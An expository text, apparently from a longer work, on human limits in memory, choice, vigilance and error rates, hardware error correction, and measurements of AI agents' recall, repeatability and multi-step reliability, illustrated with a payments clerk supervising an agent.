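Miller also reviewed a limit on how precisely people can identify simple qualities such as pitch. In one experiment, listeners assigned numbers to tones of different pitch. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. Their answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, enough to identify about six tones, no matter how many tones the experimenter added. The average across loudness, saltiness, line length and other simple qualities was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories.

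This suggests that a clerk who rates an invoice's risk from 0 to 100 may be using only about seven grades, if she judges risk as a single quality. People do much better when they can compare two things directly or judge several qualities at once. Miller suspected that the resemblance between this seven and the seven of memory span was only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". He warned against treating them as the same limit, because the limit on judgment is an amount of information, while the limit on memory span is a number of chunks.

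### Recognising, recalling and rebuilding

People can recognise far more than they can repeat from a list. In 1973 the psychologist Lionel Standing showed people thousands of pictures for a few seconds each, and they did far better than chance when he later tested which ones they recognised. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues ran a harder test with thousands of photographs of objects. Participants saw two photographs and picked the one they had seen before. The other showed a different kind of object, another object of the same kind, or the same object in a different state, such as with its door open. Participants usually chose correctly, even in the last two cases.

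Scores on such tests need a correction for guessing. Someone who remembers a share k of the pictures and guesses on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 90% means remembering about 80% of the pictures.

Recognition is easier than recall mainly because the picture is the cue, so the person only has to judge whether it is familiar. In recall, she has to find the item in memory and then produce it. A recognition answer also has to contain much less information. Choosing between two pictures takes one bit, while giving the order of a shuffled pack of cards takes about 226 bits.

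When a payment screen shows a clerk a bank account number with the question "Is this correct?", the clerk relies on recognition, but without the conditions that made it work so well in the experiments. Brady's participants knew that exactly one of the two photographs was old, and each photograph had many distinctive details. The clerk sees one number with no alternative beside it, and a number in which a forger has changed two digits may look just as familiar as the real one.

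Recall also involves reconstruction. Miller suggested that people who want to remember an event usually put it into words, remember the words, and later rebuild details that fit them. The errors of eyewitnesses are therefore not random. He cites an experiment by Carmichael, Hogan and Walter, who gave people the same simple drawings with different names. When people later redrew two circles joined by a line from memory, their drawings could look more like spectacles or more like a dumbbell, depending on the name they had been given.

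An accounts clerk might remember a call as "supplier confirmed new bank details". Months later, she may sincerely recall phoning the supplier on its usual number, when a stranger had phoned her. A note made during the call would show who phoned whom.

### Choosing among alternatives

The simplest measure of speed is the time a person takes to press a key in response to a light or sound. Across the experiments in *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware*, people took an average of 220 milliseconds for a light and 229 for a sound. Both averages are less than half of Cummings's half-second lag, but the participants were waiting for one known signal and had only one possible response.

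Choosing between responses takes longer. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, describe a 1952 experiment by the psychologist W. E. Hick, in which between two and ten lamps flashed in random order and participants pressed the key that matched each one. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Psychologists call this relation Hick's law:

reaction time = a + b log2(n + 1)

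Here n is the number of equally likely alternatives. The constant a covers the time for seeing the signal and moving the finger, and b is the extra time for each bit of information. The 1 allows for uncertainty about whether a signal will come. *Interactive Inference* (2025), a theory of how people interact with computers, treats b as a constant that researchers have to find by experiment.

With illustrative values of 0.2 seconds for both constants, the times are:

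| Alternatives (n) | log2(n + 1) | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 seconds |
| 7 | 3 | 0.8 seconds |
| 15 | 4 | 1.0 second |

Going from 7 alternatives to 15 adds no more time than going from 1 to 3. With these constants, a clerk who picks one of 15 reasons for rejecting a payment needs 1.0 second if they are all on one screen. If the designer splits them into three groups of five, she needs 0.6 seconds to choose the group and about 0.7 to choose the reason, or about 1.3 seconds in total. These times apply only if she knows the reasons and where they are. If she has to read down an unfamiliar list, the time rises roughly in proportion to its length.

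In 1953 Ray Hyman repeated the experiment with the alternatives measured in bits and found that people gained information at about 5 bits per second, which corresponds to a b of 0.2 seconds. Including the fixed time a lowers the rate. In the table, choosing among seven alternatives takes 0.8 seconds for 3 bits, or 3.75 bits per second.

In an accounts department, the clerk's total time per payment matters far more than fractions of a second. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, to people and computers working in turn. If the computer's part takes time Tc and the person's part takes Tp, a faster computer can speed up the whole task by a factor of at most Tc/Tp + 1. For example, if the AI agent needs 60 seconds to prepare a payment and the clerk needs 30 to check it, even an instantaneous agent would only triple the number of payments processed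 in a given time. To go any faster, the manager would have to shorten the checks or skip some of them.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that every kind of human behaviour they reviewed proceeds at about 10 bits per second. They count the different actions a person could take and ignore variations that don't affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

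Their main example is an expert typist who copies 120 words of English a minute, or about 10 characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. She slows down sharply when she has to type random characters.

To check whether the fingers set this limit, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, covers his eyes and then solves it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he must take in about 65 bits. In competitive memory events, people study cards or digits and reproduce them minutes later.

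| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits in 300 seconds | 4.9 |
| Recognising drawings shown for half a second | 20 bits in 0.5 seconds | 40 |

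The last row assumes that a viewer recognises two objects out of a vocabulary of 1,000, at 10 bits each.

Most of these figures come from champions or experts. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a typing study averaged 51 words a minute, or only about 4 bits per second by the same method. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports average rates in the same range for pointing with a mouse, between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second.

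Estimates for other activities are well above 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, though they say that the speech figure ignores much of the redundancy in language and that all their estimates are rough. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech but about 13 for its words. The result depends on which differences the researcher counts, so 10 is best read as an order of magnitude.

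A more basic objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. Zheng and Meister accept that the nervous system handles far more than 10 bits per second. They put the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at about 1.6 billion bits per second, and their paper is about the gap between that rate and the rate of human behaviour. The 10-bit figure describes what a person can deliberately do with the information, which is also what matters for a supervisor.

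Zheng and Meister also consider whether people absorb much more without being aware of it. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens learned only about 2 bits, or log2(180/40), because they learned only that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180. This is one striking effect, so it doesn't show that all unconscious learning needs so little information.

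If they are right, a person who took in 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Von Neumann's estimate was about ten billion times larger because he counted everything that reaches the senses. The picture experiments are consistent with the lower figure, since looking at a picture for three seconds at 10 bits per second yields 30 bits, in principle enough to tell a billion pictures apart.

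The bit rate is a poor guide to how long a decision should take, because it counts only the answer. Approving or rejecting a payment conveys at most 1 bit. If 1% of payments are wrong and a clerk always decides correctly, her decisions carry an average of 0.08 bits each. She may still need an hour to investigate a difficult case, and nearly all of that work is finding the relevant evidence.

Reading speed is a more practical limit. At 28 to 45 characters a second, the clerk needs 67 to 107 seconds to read an explanation of 3,000 characters. If the agent writes one for each of 300 payments, she needs between five and a half and nine hours to read them all. She can't save time by reading two at once. Zheng and Meister note that when two tasks compete, people consistently delay the second, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A clerk who supervises four agents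 therefore supervises each of them for only part of the day.

### Mackworth's clock

These measurements don't show whether a person can keep up her performance for hours. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this during the Second World War, after reports that radar operators on long patrols were missing signs of submarines. He published his best-known experiment in 1948.

The participant sat alone in front of a white dial with no numbers or marks. A black pointer moved around it in small, equal jumps, one every second. At irregular intervals the pointer made a double jump, and the participant had to press a key. The session lasted two hours without a break, so the pointer moved about 7,200 times, and fewer than one in a hundred of those movements was a double jump.

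Anyone who was paying attention could see a double jump, and participants detected most of them at first. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour, and their performance stayed below its starting level for the rest of the watch. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, occurred in a task that required almost no physical effort.

Detections can fall because the observer has become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or because she has become more reluctant to report a signal, which is reasonable if she has learned that signals are rare. Mackworth's basic count does not separate these causes. Psychologists separate them by also counting false alarms. They calculate sensitivity, d′, as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

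Suppose that in the morning a clerk stops 80% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.49. By noon she stops 65% of the wrong payments and 2% of the correct ones. Her d′ is now 2.44, so she can distinguish them almost as well as before but has become more cautious about stopping any. If she still stopped 5% of the correct payments at noon, her d′ would be 2.03, a loss of sensitivity. Her manager could try making it easier to query a payment in the first case, but in the second this would mostly produce more false alarms.

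Unlike a double jump, a real signal such as a wrong payment has no single visible form, and a clerk may have to open several documents to find it. Many later vigilance experiments also used students with little training, who lost nothing by missing a signal. Professionals know more and have more at stake, so their performance may decline less. But they also keep watch for months, and a two-hour experiment can't measure how that affects them.

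Signals are also much rarer in many jobs. If one invoice in 5,000 is fraudulent and a clerk checks 200 a day, she will see a fraudulent one about once every 25 working days. Experimenters have to present signals much more often to collect enough of them, so they may overestimate how well people detect very rare ones. But a clerk also talks to colleagues, answers the phone and moves between tasks, while Mackworth's participants only watched the pointer.

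### Long watches, long tasks and lost sleep

People often use the word "fatigue" for any decline at work, but experimenters produce it in different ways.

| Source of decline | What the experimenter changes | Example in the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching for rare signals | After 40 minutes of correct proposals, the clerk misses a wrong one |
| Time on task | Time spent on any continuous work | After three hours of typing in invoices, she makes more typing errors |
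| Sleep loss | Hours awake, or hours of sleep the night before | After a night with a sick child, she is slow from her first invoice |

The effects of poor sleep and long monitoring can add up. A clerk who slept badly may also be at the end of a long monitoring shift, and a researcher can't tell from her error count alone which is responsible. The researcher would have to vary the two separately, for instance by testing people who slept well and people who slept badly at the start and end of the same shift.

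In 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid compared the effects of sleep loss with those of alcohol. They kept people awake for more than a day and repeatedly tested their hand-eye coordination on a computer task. On another occasion, the same people drank alcohol at regular intervals and took the same test. Dawson and Reid then matched hours awake with the blood alcohol level that impaired performance equally. After about 24 hours without sleep, people did about as badly as they did at a blood alcohol level that is illegal for drivers in many countries.

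The comparison between alcohol and sleep loss applies to that test. The two may affect judgement, mood or memory in different proportions, so a tired clerk won't necessarily make the same mistakes as a drunk one. The experiment also didn't measure the vigilance decrement, which appears even in people who have slept well.

### Boredom or exhausted effort

Psychologists disagree about why vigilance declines. One explanation is that the task is so boring that attention wanders or, as Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues proposed in the 1990s, the person slips into responding automatically. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews instead attribute the decline to depletion, arguing that watching for rare signals is hard mental work that uses up the necessary resources faster than people can restore them.

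If boredom causes the decline, a more demanding task should reduce it by holding people's attention better, whereas if depletion is the cause, such a task should make the decline steeper. In 1979 Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity when events came quickly and people also had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, which favours depletion. People also tend to rate vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful, but this is weaker evidence because someone may find it stressful to sit still through something boring.

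Mackworth had already found that detections recovered for a time when participants in one version of the clock test received a telephone message during the watch asking them to do even better. This is difficult to explain by depletion alone, because a message can't replace resources that have run out. The recovery suggests that people partly withdraw their effort when watching no longer seems worthwhile, and that they can be persuaded to resume it.

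The explanations also suggest different remedies for the payment clerk. Her manager might relieve boredom by giving her more varied work, but if depletion is the main cause, extra work during the watch could make things worse, and she needs rest instead. Parasuraman's result also suggests reducing what she has to remember. If the invoice and the purchase order are side by side on her screen, she can compare the amounts without having to remember one of them.

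## Records of errors and recovery at work

To assess the safety of a nuclear power station, an engineer needs information beyond laboratory results, such as how often a trained operator fails to open a particular valve. Specialists call this figure a human error probability, and in principle it is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. But trained people seldom fail, and few workplaces record how often they succeed, so analysts usually have to estimate it. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, put the number of estimation methods at about fifty.

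The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann described in a 1983 handbook for the nuclear industry. According to guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the analyst visits the plant, asks operators to talk through the job, divides it into small steps and lists the possible errors at each one. She gives each error a nominal probability, then adjusts it for working conditions and for the effect of one error on the next. Finally, she lowers it to reflect the chance that someone notices the error in time. The result goes into a risk model of the whole plant, along with the failure probabilities of pumps and valves.

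### A payment check worked through HEART

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. The analyst chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a nominal error probability. She then selects the conditions that apply from a list of 38, each with a maximum multiplier, and calculates:

error probability = nominal value × the product of [(E − 1) × P + 1] for each condition

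E is the maximum multiplier, and P is the analyst's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the full effect is present.

Suppose the payment clerk checks a proposed payment against the invoice. HEART gives a routine, highly practised and rapid task a nominal error probability of 0.02. It is the end of the month and she is short of time, which has a maximum multiplier of 11. The analyst judges that a fifth of the full effect applies, so the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3. Her two screens also use the same label for different dates. Inconsistent displays have a maximum multiplier of 3, and at half the full effect the factor is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The estimated error probability is therefore 0.02 × 3 × 2 = 0.12, or about one failed check in eight.

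A colleague who then checks the same payment under the same conditions would also fail 12% of the time if he worked independently. But he may look less carefully because he knows she has approved it. In THERP's equations, if k is his error probability when working independently and a is the degree of dependence, his error probability after she has failed is a + (1 − a)k.

| Dependence | a | He fails, given that she has | Both fail |
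|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 12% | 1.4% |
| Low | 5% | 16% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 25% | 2.9% |
| High | 50% | 56% | 6.7% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 12% |

### Which values come from counted errors

The analyst's judgement strongly influences the result. If she puts the shortage of time at half its full effect instead of a fifth, the clerk's error probability doubles to 0.24. If she classifies the check as a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill, the nominal value rises to 0.16 and the estimate to 0.96. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis* says that even data-based techniques need some expert judgement.

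The multipliers have better but uneven support. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, assessed about 25,000 papers and found 180 that met their criteria, which included usable error data and at least ten participants per condition. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases only because they found no new evidence against them. They raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays from 1.2 to 3. With the old value, the estimate for the clerk would have been 6.6% instead of 12%.

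Williams invented HEART, and his company helped to fund the review. Each multiplier is also a worst-case estimate, and he and Bell used judgement to deal with outliers. They are more confident that the conditions matter than they are about the size of each effect. Their figures still give a rough order of importance. Shortage of time can multiply errors by 11 and distraction can multiply them by up to 4, while each 24 hours of lost sleep multiplies them by only 1.2. A hard deadline may therefore harm the clerk's accuracy more than a night of poor sleep.

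Much less evidence supports THERP's degrees of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that the handbook documented no basis for these values and itself recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates from trials with student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, always above THERP's moderate level. However, each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures, and the value of k had to be taken from another method. The results therefore cast doubt on the old values but do not provide reliable replacements.

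### What simulators have added

Nuclear operators train regularly in full-scale simulators, where observers can count both failures and successes. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes two databases built from such sessions. Plant staff enter the results in SACADA, the American system, while analysts study videos and logs for HuREX, the Korean one. A HuREX table from one reactor type has 45,000 rows.

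Based on counts in HuREX, trained operators following detailed procedures made about 4.3 errors per 10,000 small tasks when gathering information. When they also had an urgent additional task, the rate was about 4.5 times higher, or roughly one error in 500 tasks.

The database also contains evidence on recovery, but only for errors that operators can catch by reviewing their own or each other's work. The method's other recovery values come from a general rule about dependence.

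| Opportunity to recover | Probability that recovery fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the operator or a colleague | 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the task | Simulator data |
| A later step in the procedure that checks the result | 0.5 | Assumed |
| A full recheck once the plant is stable | 0.14 | Assumed |
| A new crew after a shift change | 0.05 | Assumed |

The assumed values match THERP's high, moderate and low degrees of dependence, so the new method still uses the old judgements. The measured values are the least favourable, with even trained crews correcting only 10% to 50% of their errors through review.

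Kim and colleagues use both databases to estimate the probability that a crew will fail to cool a reactor by another route after it loses all its feedwater. The HuREX estimate is 7.8% before the crew checks the result and 3.9% afterwards, because the analysts assume that the check catches half of the failures. Three analyses of SACADA data give 1.9%, 3.9% and 6.1%. The two databases cover different plants and procedures, but the estimates from SACADA alone still differ by a factor of three.

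This happens partly because failures in similar circumstances are rare. One SACADA analysis estimates the probability of missing a warning at 1.3%, based on two failures in 155 attempts, but the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 0.2% and 4.6%. Analysts can find more cases by including less similar situations, but then the estimate may no longer fit the job. Xing and colleagues also collected data from other industries and from experiments, and they warn that nobody has independently verified the individual data points in their draft.

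### Typing and spreadsheets

Exact, repetitive office work produces many more errors that can be counted. Maryam Garza and colleagues pooled studies of clinical research data and found errors in 0.29% of fields when one person typed them in once, and in 0.14% with double entry, where software compares two separate entries. When staff had to find the information in medical records first, the rate was 6.57%. Copying a value is apparently much easier than deciding which value to copy. If errors are independent, a clerk who types ten fields once from a clearly marked form would make at least one error in about 3% of forms, but finding values in a long contract is more like finding them in a medical record.

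In 2011 Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace compared ways of checking data entry. They randomly assigned 195 students to enter data once, enter it and check it by eye, or enter it twice and resolve any differences. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. Almost none of the errors were blank or outside the permitted range, so a simple software filter would have missed nearly all of them.

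The people who typed everything twice had to produce each value again without relying on the first attempt, and the computer compared the two entries without lapses of attention. They were no more careful by nature than the others. A clerk who reads a proposed bank account number and clicks "Approve" is checking by eye. If she typed the number from the original invoice and software compared the two, she would be much closer to double entry. Neither method helps if the invoice is forged.

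People who build spreadsheets have to choose formulas as well as type them. Raymond Panko has collected audits and experiments on spreadsheets since the 1990s, and he typically finds errors in a few percent of cells. If 2% of formulas are wrong and errors are independent, only about 5% of spreadsheets with 150 formulas will have no errors.

### The errors people notice

People often catch their own slips, which are actions that differ from what they intended. In the 1960s, Patrick Rabbitt found that participants who pressed the wrong key in a reaction-time task could correct themselves very quickly, without any signal that they had made a mistake. They already knew which key they had meant to press.

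A mistake in the intention is harder to notice than a slip, because the action matches the plan. When Carl Martin Allwood asked students to think aloud while solving statistics problems, they noticed about two thirds of their errors, but they were better at noticing slips than errors in their choice of method.

David Woods found a starker difference in 1984 when he studied experienced nuclear crews in 99 simulated emergencies. The crews detected about half of their errors in carrying out actions but none of their wrong diagnoses, which came to light only when someone from outside looked at the situation afresh. A crew with a wrong diagnosis can explain away contrary readings or fail to look for them.

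This evidence qualifies the claim in Cummings's table that people are good at correcting errors. The payment clerk will probably notice that she has typed 12,004 instead of 1,204, particularly if she sees the total. But if she has wrongly concluded that a new bank account belongs to the supplier, each payment to it will look correct to her.

### What a second person adds

Another person can bring a fresh diagnosis, but often receives the first person's diagnosis along with the work. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give about 5,000 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The hospital required two nurses to check most of the doses, and they nearly always did, but the second nurse worked independently in only about 1% of these cases. Usually the first nurse had already shared information such as the calculated dose. These shared checks did not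 clearly reduce errors compared with a single check.

The study was observational, so differences between the drugs or the nurses could have influenced the result. Douglass and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 with a randomised simulation. Nurses working in pairs always noticed a wrong vial, while those working alone noticed it about half the time. Detecting a wrong dose based on the patient's weight required a calculation, and pairs caught that error in about a third of cases and single nurses in about a tenth.

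Panko found a similar limit with spreadsheets. People inspecting one alone caught 63% of the planted errors, and groups of three caught 83%. Three people finding errors independently would have caught about 95%, but some errors are hard for everyone to see. A manager who adds a second payment clerk should therefore give her the original documents and let her reach her own answer before she sees the first clerk's.

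### Memory codes and majority votes

Conventional hardware deals with some of its faults very exactly. In 1950 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published a code that lets a machine find and correct a wrong binary digit. In its simplest common form, seven positions hold four digits of data and three check digits:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
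- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Each check digit makes the number of ones in its group even. If position 6 changes, checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position of the error. The machine then flips that digit back, regardless of what the data mean.

The code fails if two digits change. When positions 3 and 6 are both wrong, checks 1 and 4 fail, so the machine "corrects" position 5 and adds a third error. One more check digit for the whole group lets the machine detect and report a double error. Server memory commonly does this with eight check digits for every 64 digits of data. Bianca Schroeder and colleagues reported in 2009 that about 8% of the memory modules in Google's data centres had at least one correctable error per year.

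Designers can also protect whole computers with the majority vote that Kurzweil describes for single digits, by running three units at once. The vote hides a faulty unit's output but doesn't repair the unit. If nobody replaces it, the next failure may leave the remaining two in disagreement.

Three identical units also share every design error. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written software would avoid shared errors. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The programmers had worked separately but had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

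### Processors that miscalculate silently

Memory codes protect a number while a computer stores or moves it, but they can't show whether the processor calculated it correctly. If the processor produces a wrong result, the memory stores that result with valid check digits.

In 2021 engineers at Facebook described such a case. Files were disappearing during decompression, and the engineers traced the loss to one processor core. The core returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, though it correctly returned 142 for the power of 52. The program used such calculations to determine file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and did not write them out, and no hardware alarm went off.

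Google's engineers reported the same year that they found a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. One core made matching errors when encrypting and decrypting data, so a test on that core alone found no fault. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish. Operators of large data centres now check for faulty cores by running calculations with known answers, and they take suspect cores out of service. A single office computer is unlikely to have the problem, but a company with hundreds of thousands of processors must expect it.

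These findings only slightly weaken the old assumption that a calculator's arithmetic is always exact, because such faults are far rarer than typing errors. They matter more for understanding self-repair, because a machine can correct an error only if it detects it, and the designers of these processors had not provided for a core that returns a plausible wrong answer.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

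A memory code fully counts as self-repair, but it handles only the error patterns it was built for, and a voting system handles only faults that leave most units correct. Finding out whether learned models can correct a wider range of their own errors requires testing those models.

People sometimes recover from situations that no designer considered, as a few famous accident reports show. Suppose a bank changes the format of its account numbers and the payment software rejects every invoice from one country. The software has no rule for this, but a clerk can phone the bank, work out what changed and arrange the urgent payments another way.

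Nobody has a reliable rate for such recoveries. To calculate one, researchers would also need to know how often people faced an unforeseen fault and failed to fix it or made it worse. Simulator databases can't easily supply these figures, since instructors write the scenarios in advance. The HuREX method generally doesn't credit an action unless a procedure describes it or the operators have had enough training to carry it out skilfully. This caution is sensible in a safety analysis, but it excludes improvisation.

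An unforeseen fault also requires a new diagnosis, and Woods's crews never noticed on their own when their diagnosis was wrong. The clerk, for example, may mistake the rejected account numbers for typing errors and change them all back to the old format.

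## Tests of AI systems on memory, repeatability, long tasks and self-correction

Exact storage, identical answers and freedom from fatigue are advantages of conventional automation, so researchers have to test whether learned models share them.

### Weights, context and files

The payment agent can draw on its weights, its context window and external files. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model learned about the world. Nobody can look up a single fact in them, as in a database. In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions that the models had to answer from their weights alone. o4-mini got 24% right and GPT-5-thinking-mini 22%, so they seem about equally good at recall. But o4-mini answered wrongly 75% of the time and almost never declined, while GPT-5-thinking-mini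 was wrong 26% of the time and declined on 52% of the questions. An agent that relied on its weights for a bank account number might well invent one.

The context window holds the invoice, the instructions and everything the agent has done in the current session. External files, such as a supplier database or the agent's own notes, remain after the session ends and are as exact as any conventional storage. But the agent has to look in the right file, and whatever it reads goes into the context window. If it writes "new bank details confirmed" when nobody has confirmed them, the note will mislead it next month.

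Files don't necessarily keep an agent on track. In 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business over very long sessions, with access to notes and a database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. These failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

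### Longer contexts and similar items

Models use a long text less well than a short one, even when it fits easily in their context window. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) lists earlier findings that performance depends on where in the text the relevant passage is, and that it falls when researchers add irrelevant sentences or even just blank space. Kelly Hong and colleagues at the software company Chroma tested 18 models in 2025, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In one test, the models answered questions about a chat history of about 113,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They did much better when the researchers gave them only the 300 or so relevant tokens.

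In psychology, proactive interference occurs when something a person learned earlier disrupts their recall of something similar they learned later. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tests for this effect in language models. The models read a stream of updates to the same set of items and then had to give only the latest value of each. Although these values appeared just before the question, accuracy fell towards zero as the number of earlier updates grew, dropping by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling. The wrong answers were typically old values, and telling the models to ignore the earlier entries helped little.

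An agent faces a small version of this test when it reads a long email thread in which a supplier changes its bank account twice. All three account numbers are in its context window, and it may choose an old one. A database that overwrites the old number can't make this mistake. People can, and *Shared Minds*, a review of 363 articles by Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), includes memory distortions among the weaknesses that people and AI systems share. The causes may differ, but keeping the current number in one place and removing the old ones from view helps both.

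Learned models can therefore hold far more text at once than a person, who can hold three to five chunks, but unlike a database, they aren't guaranteed to retrieve a stored item. Newer models may handle more text and more interference, so an accounts department would have to repeat such tests on its own agent and longest threads.

### The same prompt, different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each position it calculates a score for every possible token, and the software normally picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. With random sampling switched off, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same text each time, but Rabanser and colleagues found that the text often varies.

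The reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order of the additions has changed the result. Computers that run language models keep more digits, but they also do billions of additions.

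A server processes requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch can change how the chip divides up the additions, and hence their order. The number of requests other users send at that moment can therefore slightly alter the token scores for the clerk's invoice. This usually makes no difference to the output, but when two tokens have almost the same score, the model may pick a different one, which can change the rest of the text.

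In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect and removed it. They asked the model Qwen3-235B a thousand times to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, with random sampling off, and got 80 different texts. All the texts began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. They then rewrote the basic operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all thousand texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, an improved version of their software took about 60% longer than the ordinary software.

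Anyone who controls the software and accepts slower answers can therefore get exactly the same output from the same input. This helps an auditor reproduce a payment decision, but it helps the clerk much less, because next month's invoice has a different date and amount, and a repeatable agent may process it quite differently.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent takes many steps, so small differences have more opportunity to grow. Rabanser and colleagues score repeated success by outcome alone, but they also measure whether an agent takes the same kinds of action in each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary. Two runs may both end in the correct payment even though the agent checked the purchase order in only one of them, and an auditor would care about that difference.

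In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Agent S3, a system that operated a computer with the help of GPT-5, attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. On the other 42% or so, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single success rate can hide much of the variation. The paper attributes such variation to randomness during execution, ambiguity in the instructions and differences in how the agent plans its approach. Removing rounding effects would eliminate only part of the randomness during execution.

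How failures are spread across tasks also matters. If every task had a 90% chance of success, an agent would complete about 35% of them in all ten attempts, much like Agent S3, but it would solve nearly all of them at least once. Agent S3 never solved 22% of its tasks. A clerk can learn to take over a type of invoice that the agent never gets right, but it is harder for her to deal with the types it gets right seven times in ten.

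METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports a similar mixture in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and gave mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count of METR's data from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Agents are thus more predictable on a given task than their average score suggests, but someone has to run the task several times to find out whether the agent succeeds consistently, fails consistently or gives mixed results.

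### Many simple steps

Conventional software can add two thousand numbers without an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do something comparable in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, so any failure had to be an error in carrying out the steps.

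The researchers used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate had been constant, it would have been at least 4.5% per turn, far higher than on the first turn, so the models were getting worse as they went along.

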